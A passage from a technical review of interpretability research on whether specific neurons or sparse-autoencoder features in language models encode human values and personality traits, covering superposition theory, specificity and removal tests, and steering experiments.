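which covers about 99% of a bell curve. To suppress a class, it sets a neuron to zero only when the activation falls inside that range. Ordinary masking sets the neuron to zero on every input. The table gives the resulting falls in accuracy, in percentage points, after edits to 50% of the units in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama.

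| Model and dataset | Target class: masking | Target class: range edit | Other classes: masking | Other classes: range edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

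The range edit suppressed the target about as well as masking and did less harm to the other classes, though in BERT neither edit lowered accuracy on those classes. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. Perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, rose from 7.0 to about 12 under masking but only to about 8 under the range edit. An exception was GPT-2 on AG-News, where confidence on the other classes fell by 22 points under the range edit and 16 under masking.

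In Llama, however, the other classes still lost 48 to 66 points. Some of this loss could come from editing nearly a third of a layer at once, regardless of what the neurons respond to. The ranges also overlap. If a neuron's activations for two classes form equally wide bell curves with averages one standard deviation apart, 93% of the second class's activations fall in the first class's range. Even at three standard deviations, 31% do. On the emotions data, the overlap in Llama was below 25% in only 4% of the comparisons between classes, and above 75% in 42% of them. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their method separates concepts only partially.

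NeuronLens answers part of the objection. A neuron that responds to several concepts can still be informative about one of them, and an edit can leave some of the others intact. ValueLocate discards this information because it records only whether a neuron's summed activation is above zero.

But a concept now corresponds to a range of a neuron's activation, and the neuron as a whole still serves several concepts. The range also depends on which classes the researcher included, since a fifth news topic could fall inside the range for business. It is also unclear whether the model itself uses these ranges. A moderate activation adds less of the same output direction than a high one, so later layers would need further nonlinear processing, or help from other neurons, to treat it as a separate concept. Haider and colleagues didn't test whether later layers do this. A range can be useful for editing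 the model even if the model doesn't store a value there.

### Competition in a moral dilemma

A neuron can also respond to a moral text for reasons mostly unrelated to morality. Dasdan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 54 prompts on moral questions and listed the neurons that were unusually active for each. They labelled a neuron as ethics-related if its Transluce description contained words such as "justice" or "harm", but excluded 88 neurons as false matches.

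About 5% of the listed neurons got the ethics label. The highest-ranked neuron with that label was typically third in 31 versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and ninth in the other prompts. Much of that difference comes from one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people. If that neuron loses its label, the typical top rank in the trolley prompts drops to sixth or seventh.

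Groups of neurons with sports in their title were among the ten largest for 8 of 17 classic dilemmas and policy questions, including some with no athletic content. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to testify against the other. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a neuron that responds to both competitive sports and strategic competition may fire on this dilemma regardless of its moral content. They offer this as an illustration and did not isolate such a neuron.

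The same thing could easily happen in a search for achievement neurons. Text about ambitious people often describes winning and outperforming others, so activation contrast could select a neuron that responds to competition. That neuron would fire on the Prisoner's Dilemma, and an observer who trusted its achievement label would conclude that the model was weighing achievement.

Shared words can mislead in a similar way. One neuron in the audit responds to phrases like "if you pull this lever". It ranked among the top five neurons without an ethics label in 7 of the 16 trolley prompts that kept the lever and varied the people, but in only 1 of the 15 that varied the mechanism. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured the effect of shared words in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared MLP activity across sentences, using 407 ambiguous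 words such as "bank". Sentences that shared a word but not its meaning produced more similar activity than sentences that shared a meaning but not the word. In the largest model, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that researchers should not count such neurons as evidence of superposition, since they may represent one thing, a word. But a neuron that fires on "power" in both an election report and an electricity bill is not specific to the value of power, whether or not superposition is the cause. Su and colleagues' instruction not to name the value in their descriptions reduces the risk of mistaking a response to a word for a response to a value, but characters who hold the same value may still share other vocabulary.

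Dasdan and colleagues hypothesize that a prompt's surface wording determines which family of neurons leads, and that the model produces its answer within that frame. They call this frame-conditioned moral computation. Their data don't establish this hypothesis. They ran no interventions, so they can't tell whether the leading neurons influenced any verdict. They also point out that representing a dilemma's subject matter may be a legitimate part of reasoning about it, and competition is plausibly relevant to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Moral words alone don't bring ethics-labelled neurons to the top either. In a prompt that asked the model to rank moral foundations such as fairness and loyalty, the highest-ranked ethics-labelled neuron was 78th.

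### Related values and unrelated concepts

A neuron that responds to two values may be tracking something they have in common. For example, a neuron that fires on text about achievement and on text about power may be responding to a concern with status, which would make it like the image neuron for pets. The label "achievement" would then be too narrow, but the neuron would not be polysemantic. Su and colleagues search for neurons for self-enhancement, which contains both values, so this overlap is not a problem for their claim.

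If a neuron responds to both achievement and power because both involve status, it should also respond to text about status in which nobody succeeds at anything or controls anyone. Editing the neuron should change achievement and power together across many subjects. If a neuron instead responds to achievement and Python code, there is no shared element to test for, and a broader label would only hide the fact that it responds to two unrelated things.

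Schwartz's theory also predicts which other values should change when one does. In *Value Portrait* (2025), steering GPT-4o towards power raised its achievement score by 0.49 and lowered its universalism score by 1.10, as the theory would suggest. *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports that the methods it calls distribution-driven shifted related values in line with the theory, while behaviour-centric methods changed them unpredictably, despite reaching the target value about as accurately. A good score on the target value is therefore weak evidence that the related values changed as predicted.

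Almost any two human concerns are related, so a researcher who sees the results first can find a link between achievement and whatever else the edit changed. To prevent this, the researcher should write down the expected changes before making the edit.

### A test for specificity

Researchers can begin the test without editing the model. They run it on a large sample of ordinary text, draw examples from the neuron's whole activation range, and estimate how much of its firing the value accounts for. The sample should include the value's typical words used in other senses and passages that express the value without those words. If a supposed achievement neuron fired as strongly on sports reports whose writers cared nothing for success as on those where success was the point, that would count against the claim that it serves only achievement.

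The second part is to edit the neurons just enough to raise the target value by a fixed amount and then measure everything else. One baseline is to edit random neurons with equal strength. A GPT-2 experiment by Ait Hou and Hwa shows why this is necessary. They replaced the activations of neurons selective for one sense of a word with their averages, then compared the change in perplexity on sentences using that sense with the change on sentences using the other. The differences were 0.66 and 2.52 for the two senses, but random neurons also gave 0.32, so a nonzero difference alone would have meant little.

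A second baseline is an instruction in the prompt that raises the target value by the same amount. For each other measure $j$, such as accuracy in arithmetic, the excess effect of the edit is

$$E_j = \Delta_j^{\text{edit}} - \Delta_j^{\text{instruction}}.$$

This helps distinguish a damaged ability from a character who won't use it, such as Chawla and Dhiman's guarded character. The instruction can have its own side effects, so a small excess is not conclusive.

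For a set of supposed achievement neurons, the main measurements would be these:

| What to measure | What would count against specificity |
|---|---|
| The other nine values | All ten scores rise together, or the changes don't follow the order predicted in advance |
| Arithmetic, factual questions and code | Performance changes by clearly more than under either baseline |
| Achievement at work, at school and in sport, in several languages and wordings | The neurons respond to achievement, or affect it, in only one of these settings |
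| Competition where achievement is not at stake | The neurons respond just as strongly |

Tests on unrelated tasks should cover a range of edit strengths. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), steering along moral directions lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points on one general benchmark, and the drop grew with the strength of the steering. This is hard to compare with the personality edits that Zheng and colleagues tested, because the models and tasks differ. But the worst of those edits reduced mathematics performance by 66 points, which would need a very good explanation before anyone called the edited neurons specific.

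Researchers should test the neurons both singly and as a set, because neurons that each respond to several things may together be more specific to the value than any one of them. If a neuron responds to related values but nothing else, a broader label such as self-enhancement may be accurate. If it also responds to contracts or Python code, it does not serve only that value. Passing these tests is less conclusive than failing them, because no list of texts and tasks covers everything a neuron might respond to.

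## Testing whether the value also lies outside the chosen neurons

A test for specificity examines only the chosen neurons, so it can't show how much of the value lies in other neurons. Superposition is the main theoretical reason to expect that some of it does, because superposition usually spreads each feature over many neurons.

### How features share dimensions

Take a layer with $d$ activations that represents $n$ features. Each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$ of length 1 and a strength $f_i$, which is zero when the feature is absent. In the standard model of superposition, which Shi and colleagues set out, the layer's activation vector $h$ is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength:

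$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, w_i$$

A later layer, or a researcher with a probe, can try to read feature $i$ back by measuring $h$ along some direction $v_i$. The reading has two parts:

$$v_i \cdot h = \underbrace{(v_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

Suppose a probe for tradition measures activity along the tradition feature's direction, which has a dot product of 0.2 with the direction for legal boilerplate. On a contract where boilerplate has strength 5 and tradition is absent, the probe reads 1. It would also read 1 on a text that expresses tradition at strength 1 and contains no boilerplate.

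If there are no more features than dimensions, the features' directions can all be at right angles, which eliminates cross-talk. Otherwise, some directions must overlap. A model can tolerate the overlap if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because an absent feature causes no cross-talk.

The smallest example has two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions:

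$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

Let each feature be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. A ReLU readout estimates $f_1$ as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. It is exactly right unless both features are active, in which case $h = 0$ and it misses both. At $p = 0.01$ this happens on one input in 10,000, and the readout recovers

$$1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{0.0001}{0.0099} \approx 99\%$$

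of each feature's variance. A linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the features are, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ contribute equally to the variation in $h$. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the layer holds almost perfectly.

The alternative to sharing is to store $f_1$ and drop $f_2$. Always treating $f_2$ as absent gives an average squared error of 0.01, while sharing gives 0.0002 for the two features together. The advantage of sharing shrinks as the features become more common and disappears at $p = 0.5$.

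*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to illustrate three features in two dimensions. Red has the direction $(1, 0)$, green $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ and blue $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. These are 120 degrees apart, so any two have an overlap of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. If only red is active, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are $1$, $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers the original strengths of $1$, $0$ and $0$ exactly.

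With two colours active, the readout starts to fail. Red at 1 and green at 0.4 give readings of 0.8 for red and −0.1 for green, so ReLU sets the green reading to zero. A better decoder could still recover the green, because no other mixture of at most two colours produces the same vector. Once three colours can be active, different mixtures can share a vector, and no decoder can tell them apart. White, with all three colours at full strength, gives the zero vector, as does black. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of a dark red (red at $\tfrac{1}{3}$) and a salmon (red at 1, green and blue at $\tfrac{2}{3}$), which also share a vector.

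In the colour example, if each of the two coordinates is a neuron, deleting the first one erases red completely. Green also activates that neuron, at $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, but most of green survives on the other neuron. A researcher who had selected the first neuron "for green" would have found a real response but missed the larger part of green's representation.

### How much overlap a large layer needs

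A result known as the Welch bound gives the least overlap that $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions can have. The largest overlap between any two of them, ignoring its sign, is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}.$$

For 100,000 features in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, the bound is 0.0153, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.1 degrees. The root-mean-square overlap over all pairs has the same minimum, so the overlap isn't limited to one unlucky pair. The bound never exceeds $1/\sqrt{4{,}096} \approx 0.0156$, however many features we add.

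Overlaps this small matter only when many features are active at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that in sparse autoencoders trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, an average of fewer than 300 learned features were active per token. If 300 other features are active at strength 1, and their overlaps of 0.0153 have random signs, the typical cross-talk is $0.0153 \times \sqrt{300} \approx 0.27$, compared with a signal of 1. If all the signs agree, the cross-talk is about 4.6 times the signal.

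Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for features that are either on or off. When the directions are well spread, a ReLU readout can identify almost every random set of up to order $d/\log n$ active features. It can identify every possible set only up to about $\sqrt{d}$ active features, even when the directions are ideally spread. Ignoring constant factors, these limits are about 360 and 64 for the Llama example. A layer could therefore hold 100,000 features and read them well on typical text but fail on particular combinations.

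### Three things that are easy to confuse

Polysemantic neurons and distributed coding are often taken as signs of superposition, but the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees has both without it. After the rotation, the activation vector is

$$h = \left(\frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Because the two directions are still at right angles, a linear readout recovers both features perfectly.

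Deleting the second neuron leaves $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which is the one-dimensional example again, apart from scale. The old linear readout for $f_1$ now gives $(f_1 - f_2)/2$, which contains $f_1$ at only half its proper strength. But if the features are rare, a new ReLU readout fitted after the deletion still recovers 99% of the variance of each, even though the layer had no superposition and has lost half its neurons.

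| Arrangement | Polysemantic neurons | Distributed coding | More features than dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, each on its own neuron | No | No | No |
| The same features, rotated by 45 degrees | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two features in opposite directions on one neuron | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three colours on two neurons | Yes | Yes, for green and blue | Yes |
| Two features on one neuron while other neurons are idle | Yes | No | No |

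Training can produce the arrangement in the last row, even though it may look wasteful. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* calls this incidental polysemanticity and shows that it can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Before training, each neuron has random weights, and by chance one neuron may be the best match for two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes. Training then strengthens both matches. If training also favours sparse activity, each feature tends to end up on a single neuron, and both features can stay on the same one.

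This should happen fairly often in a large layer. With $d$ neurons, two features have a $1/d$ chance of starting with the same best match. 256 features form 32,640 pairs, so in a layer of 4,096 neurons about eight pairs should start on a shared neuron, even though there are 16 neurons per feature. Not all of these pairs will keep sharing a neuron. But if two features push the neuron in opposite directions, training has little reason to separate them unless they often occur together, because a ReLU can keep them apart.

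The cause of polysemanticity affects how much of a value the chosen neurons cover. If a tradition feature shares its neuron with legal boilerplate by accident, the feature may still lie entirely on that neuron. The neuron would then cover the value completely but not be specific to it. If tradition shares dimensions because the layer has more features than dimensions, or if the features are rotated relative to the neurons, part of the value is probably on other neurons.

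### Toy models and trained models

*Toy Models of Superposition* showed in 2022 that training can produce superposition. The experiments trained small networks to compress artificial features into a narrow layer and reconstruct them with a ReLU. In one experiment, the network compressed five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, it represented the two most important in separate dimensions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The paper states that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

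In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied the same kind of network with 10,000 features. Narrow networks left some features out, even when all were equally common and equally important. To represent every feature, a network needed a width of roughly $E \log(n/E)$, where $E$ is the average number of active features. For 50 active features out of 10,000, that is about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. When some features were more common than others, the common ones took up more of the dimensions and had less cross-talk, and the rarest were the last to be represented.

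The evidence from language models is less direct. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes superposition in large language models as "a hypothesis, not an established fact". Researchers have found many polysemantic neurons, but rotation and incidental sharing could also explain those. Sparse autoencoders have found millions of interpretable directions, but such methods can find them even where there is no superposition. Researchers also choose the number of directions, so it is not a count of the model's features.

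Some results come closer. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports neurons in early layers that respond to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from other word combinations. Shi and colleagues note that this fits superposition but does not show that the layer held more features than neurons. They also discuss Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), who predicted from a toy model that loss should fall in inverse proportion to a model's width, and who fitted an exponent of 0.91 across open language models, close to the predicted 1. But that analysis treats each token in the vocabulary as a feature and covers only the model's final output step, so it has little bearing on how middle layers represent values.

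According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from crowding, how much from rotation and how much from accidents of training. Superposition is therefore a good reason to look for the value outside the chosen neurons, but we can't infer from it how much of the value is there.

### Is a value rare or broad?

Features that are seldom active can share neurons with the least interference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls rare features natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. A value could plausibly belong to either group.

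Values are plausibly rare in the text a model processes. Most of that text, such as code, recipes and product manuals, doesn't express tradition, for example. If 1% of passages do, a tradition feature could share its dimensions with other features with almost no interference. A model might also represent tradition through several narrower features, such as obeying one's parents or keeping religious holidays, each rarer than the value as a whole. Wei and colleagues' finding that the neurons selected for a personality trait vary with the topic would be consistent with this.

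Schwartz points out that values apply across situations. A chat model that favours benevolence should show it in advice about work, health and family, so a benevolence feature might be active in a large share of its replies.

A calculation suggests how common a feature has to be before sharing stops paying. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies how a small model divides its dimensions among features. The most important features get a full dimension each, the least important get nothing, and some in between may share. In this model, as Shi and colleagues explain, sharing is worthwhile only if a feature's kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis is high when most of the variation comes from rare, large departures from the average. For a feature that is on with probability $p$ and otherwise off, it is

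$$\frac{1 - 3p(1-p)}{p(1-p)},$$

which is 98 at $p = 0.01$ and falls to 3 at about $p = 0.21$. A feature that is active on between about a fifth and four-fifths of inputs would therefore get its own dimension or none at all. This threshold belongs to one simple model with independent features, so it shouldn't be applied literally to Llama. Still, it shows that the difference between 1% and 30% could matter a great deal.

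Features that rarely occur together can take opposite directions with little interference, so opposed values such as tradition and self-direction might share a dimension as $f_1 - f_2$. When a dilemma activates both equally, that dimension is zero, as it would be for a text about neither. Losing this distinction could be serious because values matter most in trade-offs, though the model may need only the balance between the two values to choose an answer, and $f_1 - f_2$ still provides it.

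The difficulty is partly that "active" could refer to two different features. One would respond to text that expresses tradition and would probably be active only rarely. The other would represent the model's own preference and might be active in nearly every reply. If that preference never varied, activation contrast would have no difference to detect.

The question is unsettled. To answer it, researchers would need a reliable way to find a model's value features, and would then have to count how often those features are active in ordinary use. Even if a broad value has its own dimension, it need not have its own neuron, as the rotated pair of features shows.

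### Removing the neurons and looking for the value

Researchers can test whether the value also lies outside the chosen neurons without settling the questions about superposition and polysemanticity. They remove the chosen neurons, then check whether they can still read the value from the rest of the model and whether it still governs the model's behaviour.

Removing a neuron here means stopping it from carrying information about the value. Setting its activation to zero does this but may also disrupt the model for unrelated reasons, as Yavuz's neurons for capital cities show. A less disruptive method is to replace each activation with one recorded on text that has the same format but nothing to do with the value. As a control, researchers should do the same to an equal number of random neurons in the same layers.

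The result of the reading half of the test depends heavily on which probe researchers use. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tried to remove information about which language a text is in. A frozen probe, trained before the removal, often did much worse afterward, in some cases close to chance. A probe retrained on the altered activations stayed above 99.7% accuracy at every setting. Removing directions fitted without any language labels could also disrupt the frozen probe. A frozen probe's failure therefore shows only that the old readout no longer works. The same thing happened in the 45-degree example, where the old readout lost half its strength and a new one recovered nearly everything.

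The coverage test needs a retrained probe, and preferably a nonlinear one as well, because a linear probe can miss shared features. Researchers should test both on new topics and wordings, so that neither can succeed by recognising the vocabulary of its training texts. If neither can then detect the value, that would be good evidence that little of it remains.

A probe's success is much less informative than its failure. A neuron computes its activation from the residual stream, so it can respond to tradition only if the stream already contains something that separates traditional text from other text. Removing the neuron leaves that information in place, and a strong probe may well find it. Shi and colleagues also point out that many properties of the input can be read even from networks with random weights. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore does not conclude that the surviving language information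 plays any part in generating text.

The test therefore also has to look at behaviour. The closest precedent for values may be *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which disabled neurons selected for each of 25 cultural groups in three models. Accuracy fell on questions about that culture and mostly held steady on questions about other cultures, while disabling random neurons changed little. The models still answered in the right format but chose other plausible options. This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter for that culture. However, the paper concludes only that cultural knowledge is "at least in part encoded locally", so some of it may also lie elsewhere.

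In other cases, removing a well-chosen neuron does very little. As Shi and colleagues recount, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found single neurons that detect French text. Disabling one raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model either had other ways to handle French or made little use of its French neuron.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) shows how to tell these explanations apart. It studied a model whose MLP units perform a soft form of logic, including one that distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Disabling that unit barely changed the model's predictions, but removing the whole function-versus-content direction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. The model therefore relied heavily on the feature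 but not on any one unit that carried it.

A set of neurons can also be enough to produce a behaviour without including every neuron that contributes to it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studied six neurons tied to the pattern "an" followed by a vowel. The researchers disabled nearly all other MLP neurons in the same six layers, then tried every combination of the six. They measured the distance between the altered and original predictions, where zero means no change. The distance was 4.56 with none of the six active and 0.06 with all of them active. One neuron alone reduced it to 0.68, but when that neuron was missing, some of the others could make up for it. Someone who had found only the strongest neuron could therefore show that it nearly suffices for the behaviour while missing the others.

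For a value, the behaviour to measure is the answer to open-ended dilemmas in which the value conflicts with others. Let $G$ be the difference in the value score between prompts that favour the value and prompts that oppose it. The share of the effect that survives removal is then

$$\frac{G_{\text{chosen neurons removed}}}{G_{\text{random neurons removed}}}.$$

If the difference is 2.0 points with random neurons removed and 1.6 with the chosen ones removed, 80% of the effect remains. A preference the model shows under every prompt would not appear in $G$, so researchers should also compare the scores on dilemmas with no value description.

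| Can a retrained probe read the value? | Does behaviour still follow it? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The neurons may cover the value, as far as the probes can tell |
| Yes | No | Information about the value survives, but the model needs these neurons to act on it |
| Yes | Yes | The neurons do not cover the value |
| No | Yes | The value survives in a form that the probes missed |

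The second row may be the most common outcome for a well-chosen set. It would contradict the claim that the neurons hold everything the model represents about the value, but would support the narrower claim that the value affects behaviour through them. The third row needs careful interpretation, because other parts of the model may take over only once the chosen neurons are removed. Checking whether those parts already carried the value in the intact model would help distinguish a backup from a second copy.

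If the value survives, researchers can repeat the selection in the altered model, remove the newly selected neurons, and continue until the behaviour disappears. The total number removed gives a rough idea of how widely the value is spread across the model. Researchers would need to check arithmetic and text quality throughout, since a model that can no longer write a sensible answer will also stop expressing tradition.

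### Why steering cannot replace removal

Steering changes the residual stream by adding more or less of the chosen neurons' output directions. If the answers change, later layers are sensitive to those directions, but other neurons may also add to them. Suppose 100 neurons each add one unit of a tradition direction. Multiplying the activations of ten of them by 11 adds another 100 units and doubles the total, which could change the answers a lot. Deleting the same ten neurons would leave 90% of the original amount.

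*Understanding AI from the Inside* makes a similar point about refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. A single direction in the residual stream can steer a model towards or away from refusing, but that doesn't show that the direction captures everything the model represents about refusal.

ValueLocate's weakening edits suppress the favourable neurons, which makes them more like a removal test, but they also amplify the opposing neurons. This amplification may have caused part of the fall in the value scores, so we can't infer from the low scores how much of the value the selected neurons held. Removing the favourable neurons without amplifying the opposing ones would turn the same experiment into the behavioural half of a coverage test.

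## Using sparse dictionary features as the unit

In the 45-degree example, both neurons were polysemantic, but anyone who knew the two features' directions could read both features perfectly. Sparse dictionary methods try to learn such directions from the activations, without being given a list of features.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on activations recorded from the language model. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z_i$, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

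$$z_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x - t_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $e_i$ holds the reading weights of feature $i$, $t_i$ is its threshold, $d_i$ is its direction (of length 1), and $b$ is a constant vector. Training reduces the loss

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term of the training loss penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Some versions replace the second term by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features. The dictionaries can be very large. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features.

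Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features. When the input is a contract that passes down family land by custom, the neurons' activations are $(2.2, 0.4)$. Let the autoencoder's reading weights equal the feature directions, with thresholds of 0.1 and $b = 0$.

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with $(2.2, 0.4)$ | Feature activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | $(0.8, 0.6)$ | 2.0 | 1.9 |
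| Legal boilerplate | $(0.6, -0.8)$ | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Python code | $(-1, 0)$ | −2.2 | 0 |

The decoder returns $1.9\,(0.8, 0.6) + 0.9\,(0.6, -0.8) = (2.06, 0.42)$, close to the original. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is $0.02 + 0.2 \times 2.8 = 0.58$. Activations of exactly 2 and 1 would rebuild the vector perfectly but give a loss of 0.60, so the penalty makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate both features.

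In principle, dictionary features answer the polysemanticity objection because each one responds to one thing. The first neuron takes part in all three features, so its activation of 2.2 isn't enough to tell which of them is present. The dictionary can also have more features than the layer has neurons, so it suits a layer in superposition. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues in which dictionary features were closer than neurons to having a single meaning.

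To steer with a feature, researchers usually set its activation to a chosen number $\alpha$, decode, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The result simplifies to

$$x + (\alpha - z_i)\, d_i,$$

which has the same form as an edit to a neuron. The rest of the dictionary cancels out. Successful steering is therefore evidence about one direction in the model, and says very little about whether the other features in the dictionary are right.

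A transcoder has the same two layers as an autoencoder, but it reads the vector that enters an MLP and predicts what the MLP adds to the residual stream. Its loss therefore compares $\hat{x}$ with the MLP's output instead of with $x$. An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, while a transcoder, according to Shi and colleagues, extends the method to the computation of a sublayer. Each transcoder feature reads from and writes to the same places as a neuron, so transcoders are the natural dictionaries to compare with neurons. The studies of values and traits that follow all use autoencoders.

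### Moral foundations, values and personality traits

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, started with broad moral directions and looked for narrower features within them. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios and averaged the residual-stream activations. They then subtracted the average for breaches of ordinary social norms to get a direction for the foundation. They did this in 14 models. Four of these had suitable autoencoders: two versions of Llama-3.1-8B and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. In those four, they selected, for each foundation, the ten features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity with the foundation's direction.

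For each feature, they then searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated it most strongly, and had GPT-5.1 describe what those passages had in common. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features for care formed separate clusters for physical suffering and emotional distress. In both Llama models, the features matched the foundations best in layers 15 to 19, close to where Su and colleagues found most of their value neurons. In the Qwen models, they matched best nearer the ends of the network.

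To test whether the features affect answers, Yu and colleagues steered each model with the sum of the ten feature directions, scaled to length 1. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation, the questionnaire score for that foundation rose at least as fast with this sum as with the original direction. Steering also moved scores on a 21-item Schwartz questionnaire in line with theory.

This evidence for the features is less independent than it seems, because features chosen for their alignment with a direction will add up to something like that direction. If ten features are at right angles to one another and each has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction, their sum has a cosine of $0.2 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.63$ with it. Even with 131,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the sum of the ten closest to the original direction would have a cosine of about 0.2 with it. Steering with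 those ten random directions would be a good control.

More interestingly, the sum often beat the original direction. Perhaps the original also contained traces of the scenarios' wording that the ten features left out. But Yu and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each method, which could also explain the difference.

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the chat versions of Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They took the 25 features most active on the words "your values" in the prompt and amplified them one at a time, each a hundredfold. The models played 100 invented characters, or no character, and answered questions about 17 values from ValueBench. Each answer scored +1, 0 or −1 for agreement with the value.

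Kang and colleagues then used an algorithm to infer a causal graph from each model's 2,525 sets of scores. An arrow from one value to another means that the second should change with the first. The graph connects questionnaire scores rather than features, so it doesn't show where the model represents anything. In Llama, it predicted side effects on new characters and questions moderately well. When a feature changed one value, the values that should have changed with it according to the graph did so 74% of the time, and the others changed 46% of the time. In Gemma there was little difference between the two figures, which were 57% and 51%.

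Kang and colleagues also compared their graphs with one that GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory. GPT-4o's graph predicted the changes less well, so they conclude that the models' value structure differs from the human one. But Schwartz's circle describes which values are compatible, and GPT-4o had to convert it into arrows of cause and effect, which could explain the worse predictions.

A single feature changed about four of the 17 values on average, while giving the model a character changed 14.6 in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that features are more precise. But the characters consisted of a name, gender, job and personality type, and weren't designed to change a particular value. Any weak intervention would also change few values, so the two methods should be compared when they change a chosen value by the same amount.

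The features' effects were mostly, but not always, consistent. Kang and colleagues use feature 1312 in Gemma to illustrate an effect on achievement, but its pattern of effects on ten other values carried over poorly to new characters and questions. The average similarity was 0.66, compared with at least 0.79 for the other nine features in their table.

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, used a grid search to choose how many features to raise and lower for each Big Five trait, and by how much. They worked with one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and a dictionary of 32,768 features. Before the search, they ranked the features by how much their activations differed between text high and low in the trait. The search objective rewarded expression of the trait and penalised lost accuracy on MMLU, a general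 knowledge test.

Extraversion needed the fewest features, with nine raised and four lowered. Conscientiousness needed 18 raised and 21 lowered. The search raised 25 features for openness, the upper limit of its first pass, so the best number could be higher. Judges then compared steered and unsteered text, and Courtis and Hu counted a result as correct when the judge chose the steered text more than 80% of the time.

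| Trait | Correct, language-model judges | Correct, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

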